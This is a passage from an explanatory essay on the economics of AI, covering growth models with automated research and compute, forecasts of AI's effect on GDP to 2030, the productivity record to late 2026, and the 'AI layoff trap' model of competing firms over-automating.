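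But Aghion, Jones and Jones describe a case in which partly automating research slows growth. In this case, developing a technology takes two stages, and AI speeds up only one of them. New products then replace old ones faster, so a company that pays for the other stage keeps its monopoly for a shorter time and has less reason to invest.

### Computing power as the limit

If AI could do every kind of work, what would output depend on? In Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, it depends on computing power, or compute. The economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that some finite amount of compute can replace a person in any task, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. In the simplest version of his model, output is

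Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the stock of compute and H is the compute it would take to replace the whole human workforce. This is the machines-build-machines equation again, with compute in place of machines. H is limited by the size of the population, so as Q grows, output comes to grow at the same rate as compute.

Restrepo also explains why bottlenecks would not last in such an economy. If AI did some essential tasks and people did the others, AI's work would expand every year while people's work stayed fixed. An extra unit of human work would become so valuable that it would be worth automating, however much compute that took. People might keep some work that he calls supplementary, such as crafts or hospitality, because the economy can grow without more of it. Bottlenecks can last in Jones and Tonetti's model because it allows for tasks that no amount of capital can do, a possibility Restrepo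 rules out by assumption.

Economic growth cannot be inferred directly from chip sales. A stock of chips that doubles every ten months grows by about 130% a year, but Q in Restrepo's model also has to cover the energy and machinery that physical work requires. Estimates of how much computation a brain performs also differ. Trammell and Korinek assume about 10¹⁵ computations per second to arrive at 10 million virtual researchers. Restrepo uses estimates 10 to 1,000 times higher, at which the same chips would support between ten thousand and one million researchers.

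When Restrepo adds automated science to his model, technology can improve steadily even while the population shrinks, but growth doesn't explode, partly because he takes the growth of compute as given. Higher output therefore doesn't speed up chip production. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, includes this feedback. It combines a model of how compute and better algorithms advance AI, a model of automation, and a growth model in which investment responds to the gains. It also includes adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion more expensive than gradual expansion. Users can change the assumptions in an online version. According to Trammell and Korinek, models with this feedback predict that AI could do almost all research within several years and that rapid growth would follow, though they consider parts of the calibration speculative.

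### Energy, experiments and robot factories

Energy is an obvious possible limit on this process. Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that this share is not noticeably rising. People also use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface, but if energy use rose in line with output at 20% a year, it would be 5,000 times as high after 47 years. Their argument therefore holds for several decades of very fast growth. Beyond that, technology would have to keep reducing the energy needed for each unit of output, and Trammell and Korinek accept that growth with fixed resources and fixed technology can't continue forever.

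Physical experiments could limit research even if thinking became almost free. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and a five-year drug trial would still take years with a million virtual scientists. Much useful knowledge also comes from making and using things. If these constraints are strong enough, technology can advance only so fast, and adding researchers only brings progress closer to that limit. Better tools might raise the limit, and large AI systems may be able to divide work among themselves better than teams of people can. An automated economy would also produce more of the practical experience that research needs. But nobody has measured how much of research must happen in sequence, so this objection remains open.

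The third objection concerns how fast robots could make robots. An actual robot depends on mines, chip factories and power stations, and A in the first equation measures how quickly that whole system can reproduce itself. Jones and Tonetti set the present stock of capital at 2.5 times a year's output, so capital and workers together now produce about 40% of the capital stock's value each year. Suppose a fully automated economy did no better, saved 20% of its output and lost 5% of its machines to wear each year. It would grow by

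0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.03,

or 3% a year. Full automation does not guarantee fast growth, then, unless machines also become cheaper or more productive, or people save more.

Growth could in principle be much faster than it is now. Trammell (*GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, 2026) points out that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and he sees no reason why robots with a specialised supply chain could not eventually do better. But an octopus needs enough food to do this, and it builds itself from materials already in the sea, so the comparison tells us little about the next few decades. Trammell and Korinek have also looked at supply chains for robots and computer equipment, and found little sign so far that machines are starting to multiply explosively.

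Trammell is very unsure how much growth would speed up. His median guess is that it peaks at about ten times today's rate, but he also takes much higher and much lower rates seriously. He sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply permanently holds GDP back before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. This could be something such as natural resources, beaches, cleared flight paths for private jets, or the human touch.

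### Why GDP growth could stay slow

GDP growth might also stay low while the economy's capacity to produce things grew rapidly. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth rates of the quantities of different goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. As people get enough of one good, they spend a larger share of their money on others, and if the output of those goods grows slowly, GDP does too.

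Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, 5% more of it every year. Then somebody invents string quartets, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. Nobody has to give up any food, and people are better off because they can now hear music. But as food becomes abundant, an additional meal is worth less and less to them, and more of their spending goes to music. When quartets account for 80% of spending, GDP grows by

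0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%.

In the long run the rate falls to 1%. A government could raise GDP growth by banning the quartets, though this would make everyone worse off.

The same could happen after full automation. Suppose robots double the output of all of today's goods each year, and people come to spend only 1% of their money on those goods. The other 99% goes to new goods whose quantities grow by 1% a year. GDP then grows by 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 2% a year, much as it does in rich countries now.

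This differs from the weak links argument, in which essential tasks limit how much an economy can produce. Here robots could do every task, including producing new goods, and spending would keep moving to whatever was still scarce. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* explains a similar result in growth models where extra researchers develop more kinds of goods. Research effort per good stays the same in these models, so more researchers add variety without raising the long-run growth rate.

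Trammell thinks a large acceleration in measured growth is entirely possible, because people might keep wanting more of the goods that robots can multiply fastest. He does not claim that slow measured growth is likely, but GDP growth of 2% or 3% several decades from now would not prove that machines had failed to take over most work. Employment and the labour share would be better evidence of whether they had.

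## How much do forecasters expect by the 2030s, and what has happened so far?

Forecasts of what AI will add to the economy over the next decade run from a gain too small to notice to growth of 30% a year. Popular comparisons often hide how wide this range is by confusing totals with yearly rates. For example, *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) describes a 25-fold difference between two economists' figures. In the 2024 version of *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), Daron Acemoglu of MIT projected that AI would raise US productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years, while scenarios by Anton Korinek reach GDP growth of 18% in a single year. Acemoglu's figure comes to about 0.07% a year, as Tyler Cowen pointed out in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The yearly figures therefore differ about 250-fold.

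The table below shows totals and yearly rates in separate columns. The figures for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the bank Goldman Sachs come from Shenk. In *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) compares AI that works autonomously with AI that only assists people. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) work out three scenarios for 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. Figures in italics are conversions, and those for ten-year forecasts assume the same gain every year.

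| Forecast | Measure and period | Total gain by the end | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US productivity, ten years | 0.71% | *0.07 points* |
| OECD | Productivity, ten years | *about 5%* | about 0.5 points |
| Goldman Sachs | Productivity, ten years | *about 16%* | 1.5 points |
| Korinek and colleagues | US GDP, to the start of 2030 | 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% | *0.4, 3.4 or 13.4 points in the final year* |
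| Sytsma | GDP with autonomous AI against GDP with assistive AI, 2025–2045 | 3 to almost 4 times as large | mean 3.8 points, median 2.6 |
| Top of Shenk's range | GDP, ten years | *about 14 times as large* | 30 points |

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu multiplies two numbers: the share of output that comes from tasks AI will affect, and the average cost saving on those tasks. The reasoning, a version of what economists call Hulten's theorem, is that if a task accounts for 1% of all spending and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.1% more with the same resources. Shenk gives the affected share as about 5% of output. A total of 0.71% then implies an average saving of about 14%:

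0.05 × 0.14 = 0.007, or 0.7%.

Even if AI did the affected tasks for free, the formula would give a gain of only 5% over ten years. The gain could be larger if AI affected a bigger share of tasks. If it affected half of all output and the saving stayed at 14%, the gain would be 7%. If the saving also rose to 50%, the gain would be 25%, or about 2.3% a year.

Acemoglu keeps the share low because he thinks AI will learn some tasks much more easily than others. Transcribing a recording is easier to learn because it is clear what a good result looks like and how to get there. Diagnosing a cough is harder because the right answer depends on the patient's circumstances, and the doctor may never find out whether the diagnosis was correct. Without that feedback, Acemoglu argues, AI can imitate the average doctor but not do better. Allowing for these hard tasks lowers his forecast to less than 0.55%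 over ten years.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, mainly objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out its effect on research. The critic thinks even a modest change, such as more fields making advances through computing, could double productivity growth. Acemoglu's formula can't produce that result with any realistic inputs, because it measures a one-time saving on existing tasks.

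### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and their three co-authors use a similar product within a model of the whole US economy. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. Anthropic has an interest in how important people expect AI to be, and some of the starting figures come from data on the use of its AI model Claude. The authors say the views are their own, and they have put the economic model online so that anyone can change the assumptions.

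The model treats work as many separate tasks, such as reviewing one contract, each done by either a person or a machine. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so bottlenecks limit the gains. AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work, which employ 62% of American workers. When AI does a task alone, the income from it goes to the owners of capital, but when AI assists, the worker keeps the task. In two of the scenarios, automation also creates some new tasks for people.

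In the model, higher returns then attract more capital, up to a limit, and higher output pays for more research. Workers who lose cognitive jobs have to look for others, mostly in occupations such as construction or repair, where their experience is of little use.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Survey median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% | 44% |
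| Share of that work in which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% | 47% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +8.6% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% | 57.2% |
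| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% | +0.6% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% | +6.4% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% | 4.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

The first three rows explain most of the difference in output. Multiplying them together, and then by the labour share of 0.6, gives the approximate gain in productivity:

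modest: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.7%

extreme: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 14%

The last factor is the natural logarithm of the productivity gain, so 0.30 means a 35% gain and 0.80 means a 123% gain. The modest scenario gives the same effect as Acemoglu's estimate, but by 2030. Each of the three factors is at most three times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but multiplied together they make the effect 20 times as large. GDP rises by more than productivity because the economy also adds machines.

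In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, so workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI. Owners of capital receive the entire gain. Among workers, cognitive occupations lose 31% of their total pay and other occupations gain a similar amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, could make up the cognitive workers' loss.

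These results depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet. If the supply of capital responds much less to higher returns, the average wage in the extreme scenario falls by 9% instead of rising by 10%. If it responds without limit, the average wage rises by 30%. If cognitive wages adjust immediately, they fall by 42%, but hardly any cognitive workers lose their jobs for long. The model is therefore a better guide to the size of the disruption than to who would bear it.

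The model also leaves out robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. That makes the large pay rise for electricians and builders look safer than it is, because no machine in the model can learn their work. The model also leaves out the fall in demand when people lose their jobs. If an unemployed accountant stops eating out, restaurants in the model don't lay off waiters, so actual unemployment could be higher than the model projects. It assumes that an accountant who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage immediately. It omits financial crises, politics and catastrophic risks, and its scenarios have no probabilities attached.

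The survey column comes from a representative sample of 10,980 American adults, whom Korinek and colleagues questioned in August 2026. The questions covered what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will need to find a new occupation. The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals on six of eight tasks by 2030. But opinions varied widely, and while 39% expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, 40% said it never would.

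The GDP result came from the model, not from respondents' own forecasts. The researchers entered each person's answers and reported the median result, which was close to the substantial scenario. Only 3,259 people, about 30% of the sample, answered all the necessary questions, and the model's other settings came from the substantial scenario. The survey shows what some Americans expect of the technology, but it is not independent evidence that GDP will rise by 8%.

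### Why the forecasts differ

Shenk traces the disagreement to which tasks AI can do, how fast institutions will adopt it, and whether it can automate discovery. In the formula above, the first two determine the share of work AI can do and the share in which people use it. Discovery differs because automating it could keep raising productivity year after year.

Korinek rejects Acemoglu's division of tasks into easy and hard ones. He sees a continuous range of difficulty and expects AI to do harder tasks as developers use more data and computing power. AI already passes medical licensing exams, but it struggles to fold laundry. Success in mathematics wouldn't show which view is right, because a computer can check a formal proof, and no comparable check exists for a lesson or a hiring decision. Shenk suggests watching wages. If copywriters' pay falls while that of nurses and teachers holds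 up, Acemoglu's division would look right. If pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining can explain, AI is probably starting to do the hard tasks too.

The OECD and Goldman Sachs forecasts differ by one percentage point a year, mostly because they make different assumptions about how quickly AI will be adopted. OECD economists expect regulation, licensing and liability to slow adoption. Even if software reads scans better than most radiologists, it still needs regulatory approval, a way for hospitals to bill insurers, and rules on who pays if it misses a tumour. Goldman Sachs expects profits to overcome such obstacles, as they did with electricity and computers. But those took about 40 and 20 years to spread, which suggests AI could also start slowly. It might spread faster by doing some of the compliance work itself. Adoption in health care and other heavily regulated sectors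 would be the most useful evidence, since technology companies face few of these barriers.

Without automated discovery, AI would probably raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, as earlier technologies did. In May 2026, Shenk saw no clear rise in US patents per researcher and no faster drug approvals. Both measures lag, so many discoveries that AI contributed to in 2025 or 2026 would not appear in them yet. Korinek and colleagues find that faster research adds well under 1% to productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario. They consider this a likely lower bound because their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

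Sytsma's study gives discovery a much larger role. In his Tool World, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In his Agent World, AI can do their work alone, and companies can make copies of it. He ran the model for 2025 to 2045 with many combinations of assumptions. Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, but a minority of runs with explosive growth raised that average, and the median gap was only 2.6 points. Those runs probably explain why Agent World's GDP in 2045 is three to almost four times Tool World's in the report, since a steady gap of 3.8 points would make it only about twice as large.

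The most important factors were how much computing power it takes to run an AI agent and how much of the economy's investment goes into computing. Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of the runs, because the agents were inefficient and there was too little computing power to run them. Tool World grew only 0.2 percentage points a year faster than the baseline.

Sytsma estimates that restricting AI to tools until 2045 would be worthwhile only if the benefits in safety, stability or fairness were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. He calls his results an upper bound because he assumes that autonomous AI is safe and that switching to it causes no major costs. The way he defines Tool World also largely determines how the two worlds rank, because the definition makes human population growth a limit on research, as Sytsma acknowledges.

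### The record to late 2026

In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, according to Census Bureau data that Korinek and colleagues cite. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%, because larger firms were more likely to use AI. But these firms used it for few tasks, and only some of the time. Korinek and colleagues therefore estimate that by mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of work, but that people used it in only a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. Assuming the productivity gains in their scenarios, AI would so far have raised US productivity by a total of 0.25% to 0.4%.

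People's sense of how much AI speeds them up can differ greatly from what their employer gains. An analysis of conversations with Claude suggests that it makes users about five times as productive at the tasks they use it for. Korinek and colleagues base their scenarios on trials and data from leading firms, which point to gains of roughly 35% to 57%. Somebody still has to check a quickly written draft, and finishing it sooner doesn't help much if the client takes a week to reply.

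A total gain of 0.4% would be too small to see in national statistics. US output per hour grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Generative AI can't explain the whole improvement, since ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6%, but quarterly figures are volatile, as Mutikani notes in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*. In the same release, statisticians raised their figure for the second quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%, a revision ten times the yearly effect Acemoglu expects from AI.

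Output per worker in the US information sector rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7% a year since 2010. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) presents this as a possible early effect of AI. But the sector employs only 1.8% of workers, and it includes data centres, where output per worker can rise simply because they install more servers.

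Building AI has a clearer effect on GDP than using it. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports annualised GDP growth of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, with investment in computers and related equipment up 37.4%. Chip imports offset part of the gain, and home building fell as data centres competed with it for resources. Such an investment boom would raise GDP for a while even if the data centres turned out to be useless.

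The job figures don't show mass displacement either. Layoffs in September 2026 were little changed at 1.6 million, and hiring was roughly stable. But total hiring could remain stable while firms took on fewer beginners, so AI might affect young people before it shows up in layoffs. Korinek and colleagues cite mixed evidence on starting wages in the most exposed occupations. The labour share in US business fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Automation would cause such a fall, but the labour share had been falling for decades before generative AI.

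### Why AI's growth is hard to see in GDP

In *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), Korinek and McKelvey tried to measure AI production directly. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, US spending on computing power rose about 2.4-fold, from 90 billion dollars in 2024 to 219 billion in 2025. Over the same year, AI output adjusted for quality rose almost 24-fold, which implies that the price of a given amount of AI work fell by about 90%. Korinek has since joined Anthropic but did most of this research beforehand.

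The 24-fold increase does not appear in GDP because much AI output is used to produce something else. A law firm that gets 24 times as much work from its software adds to GDP only if it provides more or better legal services. A reader commenting on the Import AI summary disagreed with Korinek and McKelvey, arguing that GDP is working as intended and will show the effects of AI once they occur. That seems partly right, because Korinek and McKelvey adjust for quality using benchmark scores, which don't measure how much a better answer is worth to the person who asked for it.

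But GDP can also miss real gains. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had added 160 billion dollars to true US GDP since 2022, most of which the official figures left out, according to Fortune (2025). That is about half a percent of GDP, more than the entire productivity gain estimated above. Companies may also spend money reorganising their work around AI, an investment in future output that statisticians may record as an ordinary expense. Brookings' *Counting AI* cites research that found about 800 billion dollars of such uncounted US investment in 2003, long before generative AI.

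### Which forecasts the record can tell apart

Explosive growth has not begun, but few people claimed that it would by 2026. The extra 1.5 percentage points of yearly productivity growth that Goldman Sachs forecast do not seem to have fully arrived either. They would raise growth to about 3%, from 1.5% in 2007 to 2019, but the latest yearly figure is 2.1%. Goldman Sachs forecast an average over a decade, so the gain could still come later.

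Nobody can tell from the data whether AI is having the effect Acemoglu forecasts or no effect at all, and it may never be possible. An effect of half a percentage point a year, as the OECD forecasts, would also be hard to detect within a few years, because productivity growth has changed by more than that for other reasons. In May, Shenk judged that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics, but added that the optimists' forecasts are about later years.

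The three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues start from the same figures for mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them arises after 2027. AI adoption should indicate which scenario is unfolding earlier than GDP does. The share of feasible work in which people use AI rises from 10% to 60% in three and a half years in the extreme scenario, but only doubles in the modest one. By the start of 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in the extreme scenario. In the modest scenario, growth is 2.4% and unemployment is 3.9%, which would be ordinary even without AI.

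## Why might competing firms automate more than is good for them?

Much of the pressure to automate comes from ordinary competition, which usually benefits customers. Suppose two firms each charge small shops 100 dollars a month for bookkeeping, which just covers their costs. One buys software that cuts its cost to 60 dollars and lowers its price to 80. The other has to buy the software too or lose its customers. Once both have it, they undercut each other until the price is close to 60 dollars.

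Neither firm ends up much richer than before. Both would have made far more money if they had agreed to install the software and keep charging 100 dollars. But the shop saves almost 40 dollars a month, so the firms' low profits don't mean that anything has gone wrong. As with the translator, the gain to the whole economy depends on whether the bookkeepers who lose their jobs find other work.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that competing firms can automate so much that owners and workers both lose, even if every manager sees it coming. Laid-off workers who don't replace their lost wages buy less, and most of what they stop buying came from firms other than their old employer. Each firm therefore keeps all of its savings from automation but bears only a small part of the lost sales.

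### The layoff trap

The model has N identical firms. Each has the same number of tasks, with one worker on each, and chooses what fraction α of them to automate. Each automated task saves the firm s, the wage w minus the cost of the AI. The firm also has to fit the AI into its work, which gets harder with each task. Once it has automated a fraction α of its tasks, integrating the next one costs kα, so a higher k means more friction.

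The remaining quantity, ℓ, is the spending that the firms together lose when one of them displaces a worker:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

Here λ is the share of their income that workers spend on these firms' products, and η is the share of lost wages that displaced workers get back from new jobs or benefits. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage, λ is 0.5 and η is 0.3. If we set the wage to 1, s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. We can also set k to 1.

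Now consider a firm deciding whether to automate one more task. It saves s and pays kα for integration. Total spending falls by ℓ, but the firms share that spending equally, so this firm's own revenue falls by only ℓ/N. It goes on automating until the saving no longer exceeds the two costs, which happens at

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the firms decided together, each would automate one more task at the same time. Total spending would fall by Nℓ, and each firm would lose ℓ instead of ℓ/N. Their combined profit is therefore highest at

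α = (s − ℓ)/k.

With the numbers above, firms would jointly do best by automating 35% of tasks (0.7 − 0.35). Two competing firms each automate 52.5% (0.7 − 0.175). The table shows what the same formulas imply for owners and workers.

| | Tasks automated | Each firm's extra profit, as a share of its original wage bill | Workers' income compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms decide jointly | 35% | 6.1% | 76% |
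| 2 competing firms | 52.5% | 4.6% | 63% |
| 10 competing firms | 66.5% | 1.2% | 53% |
| Very many firms | 70% | 0% | 51% |

With very many firms, competition eliminates the owners' entire gain from automation. They save 49% of their wage bill, but they spend half of the savings on integration and lose the other half through lower sales. Workers lose almost half their income. They would still lose a quarter of it at the joint optimum, the level of automation that is best for the owners as a group but not for workers.

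A promise to hold back would not help. Suppose ten firms agree to stop at 35% and one of them secretly goes on to 66.5%. Its profit rises by another 5% of its original wage bill, while the other nine lose about twice that amount between them. If the others break the agreement too, 66.5% is still the firm's best choice, because their layoffs reduce its sales by the same amount whatever it does. Economists call this a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best regardless of what others do. Each firm in this version of the model would automate just as much if its rivals automated nothing, so firms aren't copying one another out of fear.

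A monopolist (N = 1) bears the whole loss of sales that its automation causes, so it stops automating at 35% of its own accord. This happens only because, in the model, the monopolist sells its workers half of everything they buy. A monopoly railway would still ignore the sales that supermarkets lost when its former drivers spent less. Real monopolists also tend to raise prices and restrict output, which the model leaves out.

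For the same reason, the model predicts little excess automation in any single industry. Call-centre workers, for example, spend hardly any of their wages on call centres. If λ were 1% instead of 50%, ℓ would be 0.007, and even a very large number of competing firms would automate only 0.7 percentage points more than their joint optimum. The gap is large only if the firms produce most of what ordinary people buy and AI displaces workers across most of them at once. An agreement to limit automation would then have to cover a large part of the economy.

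### Cheaper AI and more productive AI

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that better AI makes the problem worse, but this depends on the kind of improvement. If AI becomes cheaper, so that s rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the jointly optimal level of automation rises to 45% and the level that very many competing firms would choose rises to 80%, so the gap stays at 35 points.

Firms over-automate even more if AI produces more per task than a person did. A firm that automates more than its rivals then has more to sell and takes a larger share of customers' spending, so every firm has a further reason to automate. When they have all expanded, each is back to its original market share and customers have no more money than before, but the extra layoffs remain. The paper calls this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

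If AI becomes cheap and easy to install, however, the gap disappears. In the example, once k falls to 0.35, the firms would automate every task even if they decided jointly. The trap therefore exists only during a transition, while owners would still do better to leave some tasks to people. After that, full automation would be in the owners' interest, but workers would still lose their wages.

### Changing the assumptions

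The basic model makes the extreme assumption that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. Relaxing it has little effect, because an owner's extra spending, like a worker's lost spending, spreads over all the firms. If owners spend half their profits on those products, ten firms behave as though there were 5.5 of them, and each automates 63.6% of its tasks instead of 66.5%. With very many firms, the owners' spending makes practically no difference to the gap.

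The model also holds wages fixed. In reality, displaced workers would compete for the remaining jobs and push pay down, making people cheaper relative to AI. Suppose the wage falls from 1 to 0.8 while AI still costs 0.3. Then s is 0.5 and ℓ is 0.28. If there are very many firms, they automate 50% of tasks, though 22% would be best for them jointly. The gap shrinks from 35 points to 28. It closes only when the wage falls to 0.3, the cost of AI. Firms then have no reason to automate, but workers earn less than a third of their former pay.

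New firms entering the market don't solve the problem either, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find a case where the threat of automation can keep them out. Suppose integration costs nothing, s is 0.1 and ℓ is 0.35. With three firms in the market, each would lose 0.117 in sales for every 0.1 it saved, so none automates. With four, each would lose only 0.0875, so all of them automate everything. A fourth firm that foresees this may stay out, in which case the three existing firms keep their workers and earn comfortable profits without new competition.

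This result depends most on the assumption that displaced workers recover only part of their income. If they recovered 80% of it, ℓ would be 0.1, and a very large number of competing firms would automate 70% of tasks, when 60% would be best for them jointly. If they recovered all of it, the two figures would be equal. If they found jobs that paid 20% more than their old ones, the joint optimum would be 80%, and competing firms would automate too little, because each would receive only a small share of the extra spending it created. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that this could happen, and mention the skilled jobs that come with building data centres and power supplies, but they cite research showing that displaced workers have typically suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

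### Cheaper goods, investment and interest rates

Some of the revenue the firms lose benefits buyers through lower prices. In the basic model, output is fixed and the firms always sell everything they make, so when people spend less, prices fall. The very many firms that automate 70% of their tasks still produce as much as before. Anyone whose income hasn't fallen can therefore buy more, as the shop could when bookkeeping became cheaper. Similarly, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that in the version where AI raises output, their measure of welfare understates what people can consume because it adds up money.

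If displaced workers stay idle, the economy still suffers a real loss, because it uses chips, electricity and engineers' time to do work that people were available to do. How long the loss lasts depends on what happens to the money that no longer goes to wages. It goes to owners, who save a larger share of their income than workers do. In a smoothly working economy, interest rates would fall until somebody borrowed the extra savings to build houses, factories or data centres. Total spending would then hold up, and the people doing the building would earn wages.

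Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that this adjustment can fail. Interest rates may already be near zero, or workers may have lost their income permanently and be unable to borrow to keep spending. Even if rich owners spend more, they may want luxuries, and a company that makes cheap clothes can't quickly switch to making yachts. These are serious possibilities, but the argument works only if at least some of them hold. Interest rates are not always near zero, and companies can retool given enough time.

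Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, start from a similar worry but reach a more hopeful result. In their model, automation moves income away from workers, who spend most of what they earn, and this can cause a slump. A central bank can turn the slump into a boom by loosening monetary policy, although AI would worsen the short-run trade-off between inflation and employment. And because monetary policy acts on total spending, it could keep total employment up while the shops that served laid-off bookkeepers still closed.

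The paper's evidence of weakening demand is ambiguous. In the first quarter of 2026, business investment overtook consumer spending as the largest contributor to US growth, and in March the personal saving rate fell to 3.6%, its lowest since late 2022. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider both figures consistent with strain on consumers. But the growth figures could equally mean that investment is making up for weaker consumer spending, as the optimists expect. The low saving rate could mean that households are struggling, or that they feel secure enough to spend.

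Others expect displaced workers to find new jobs. Tyler Cowen predicted in a talk that AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment, but he thought the psychological and institutional costs of adjusting might be harder to deal with than unemployment (Fortune, 2026). David George, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with money in AI, went further and called the "AI job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy" (Fortune, 2026). Neither man was answering *The AI Layoff Trap*, but if they are right about jobs, η is high and the trap is small. Cowen's point about adjustment is also consistent with a trap that lasts several years.

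### Published replies

In *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, Scott Santens, who campaigns for a universal basic income (UBI), accepts the basic mechanism in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's paper but objects to how it treats UBI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the firms' incentives. Their basic income is a fixed sum that doesn't change the loss from each layoff, so Santens says they built the conclusion into the assumption. He thinks a guaranteed income would also help people retrain or hold out for a better job, which would raise η.

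Santens also rejects the comparison with pollution that a corrective tax suggests. He argues that smoke does harm wherever it goes, whereas automation hurts firms in this model only because displaced workers lose income. He is right by the paper's formula, since ℓ is zero if those workers lose no income. But the model cannot show whether a basic income would raise η as much as he hopes.

From the left, Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes, and AI* treats the trap as a version of Karl Marx's idea that competition forces firms into actions that undermine the system they depend on. It argues that a tax is too mild a remedy and that society should coordinate investment. It also describes the work of the economist James Crotty, who argued that companies often make huge investments because they fear what will happen if their rivals invest first. A company might do so even if it thought the technology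 overrated, and might overspend on AI that never pays for itself. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model, by contrast, automation does cut costs, and firms would choose it even without rivals.

According to NDTV's *AI Layoff Trap*, Tsoukalas has tried to calm some of the reaction by saying that the paper is neither a prediction that AI will crash the economy nor an argument against AI. He argues that most debate is about what to do after automation, while part of the problem lies earlier, in the incentive to automate.

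### So-so automation and workers who cannot borrow

Firms could also automate too much for reasons unrelated to lost customers. In 2020, Acemoglu and Restrepo argued that technological development may tend towards "so-so" automation, which displaces workers without making production much more efficient. Suppose a shop pays a cashier 20 dollars an hour and a machine can do the same work for 19. If the shop replaces her, it saves one dollar an hour and she loses 20. If the machine cost only 2 dollars an hour, she would lose the same amount, but the shop would save 18. It could use that money to cut prices or expand, which could do much more to create work for other people than a saving of one dollar.

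So-so automation also makes the layoff trap more damaging. Suppose integration is free, AI saves only 0.2 per task, and each displaced worker still costs the firms 0.35 in sales. With ten firms, each bears only a tenth of the sales lost when it automates a task, so it gains 0.2 − 0.035, or 0.165. All ten therefore automate everything, and each ends up 0.15 per task worse off than if none of them had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. No amount of automation is good for owners as a group here, whereas some was in the earlier example with s at 0.7.

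In a 2026 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo make a related argument about workers whose jobs pay more than they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a factory pays a machinist $30 an hour, her next best job would pay $20, and a machine costs $25 an hour. The factory saves $5 by replacing her. But the economy spends $25 on the machine and gains only the $20 of work she does in her new job, so it is $5 poorer. Firms have the most reason to automate well-paid jobs, and in such cases their savings can come entirely out of the worker's pay.

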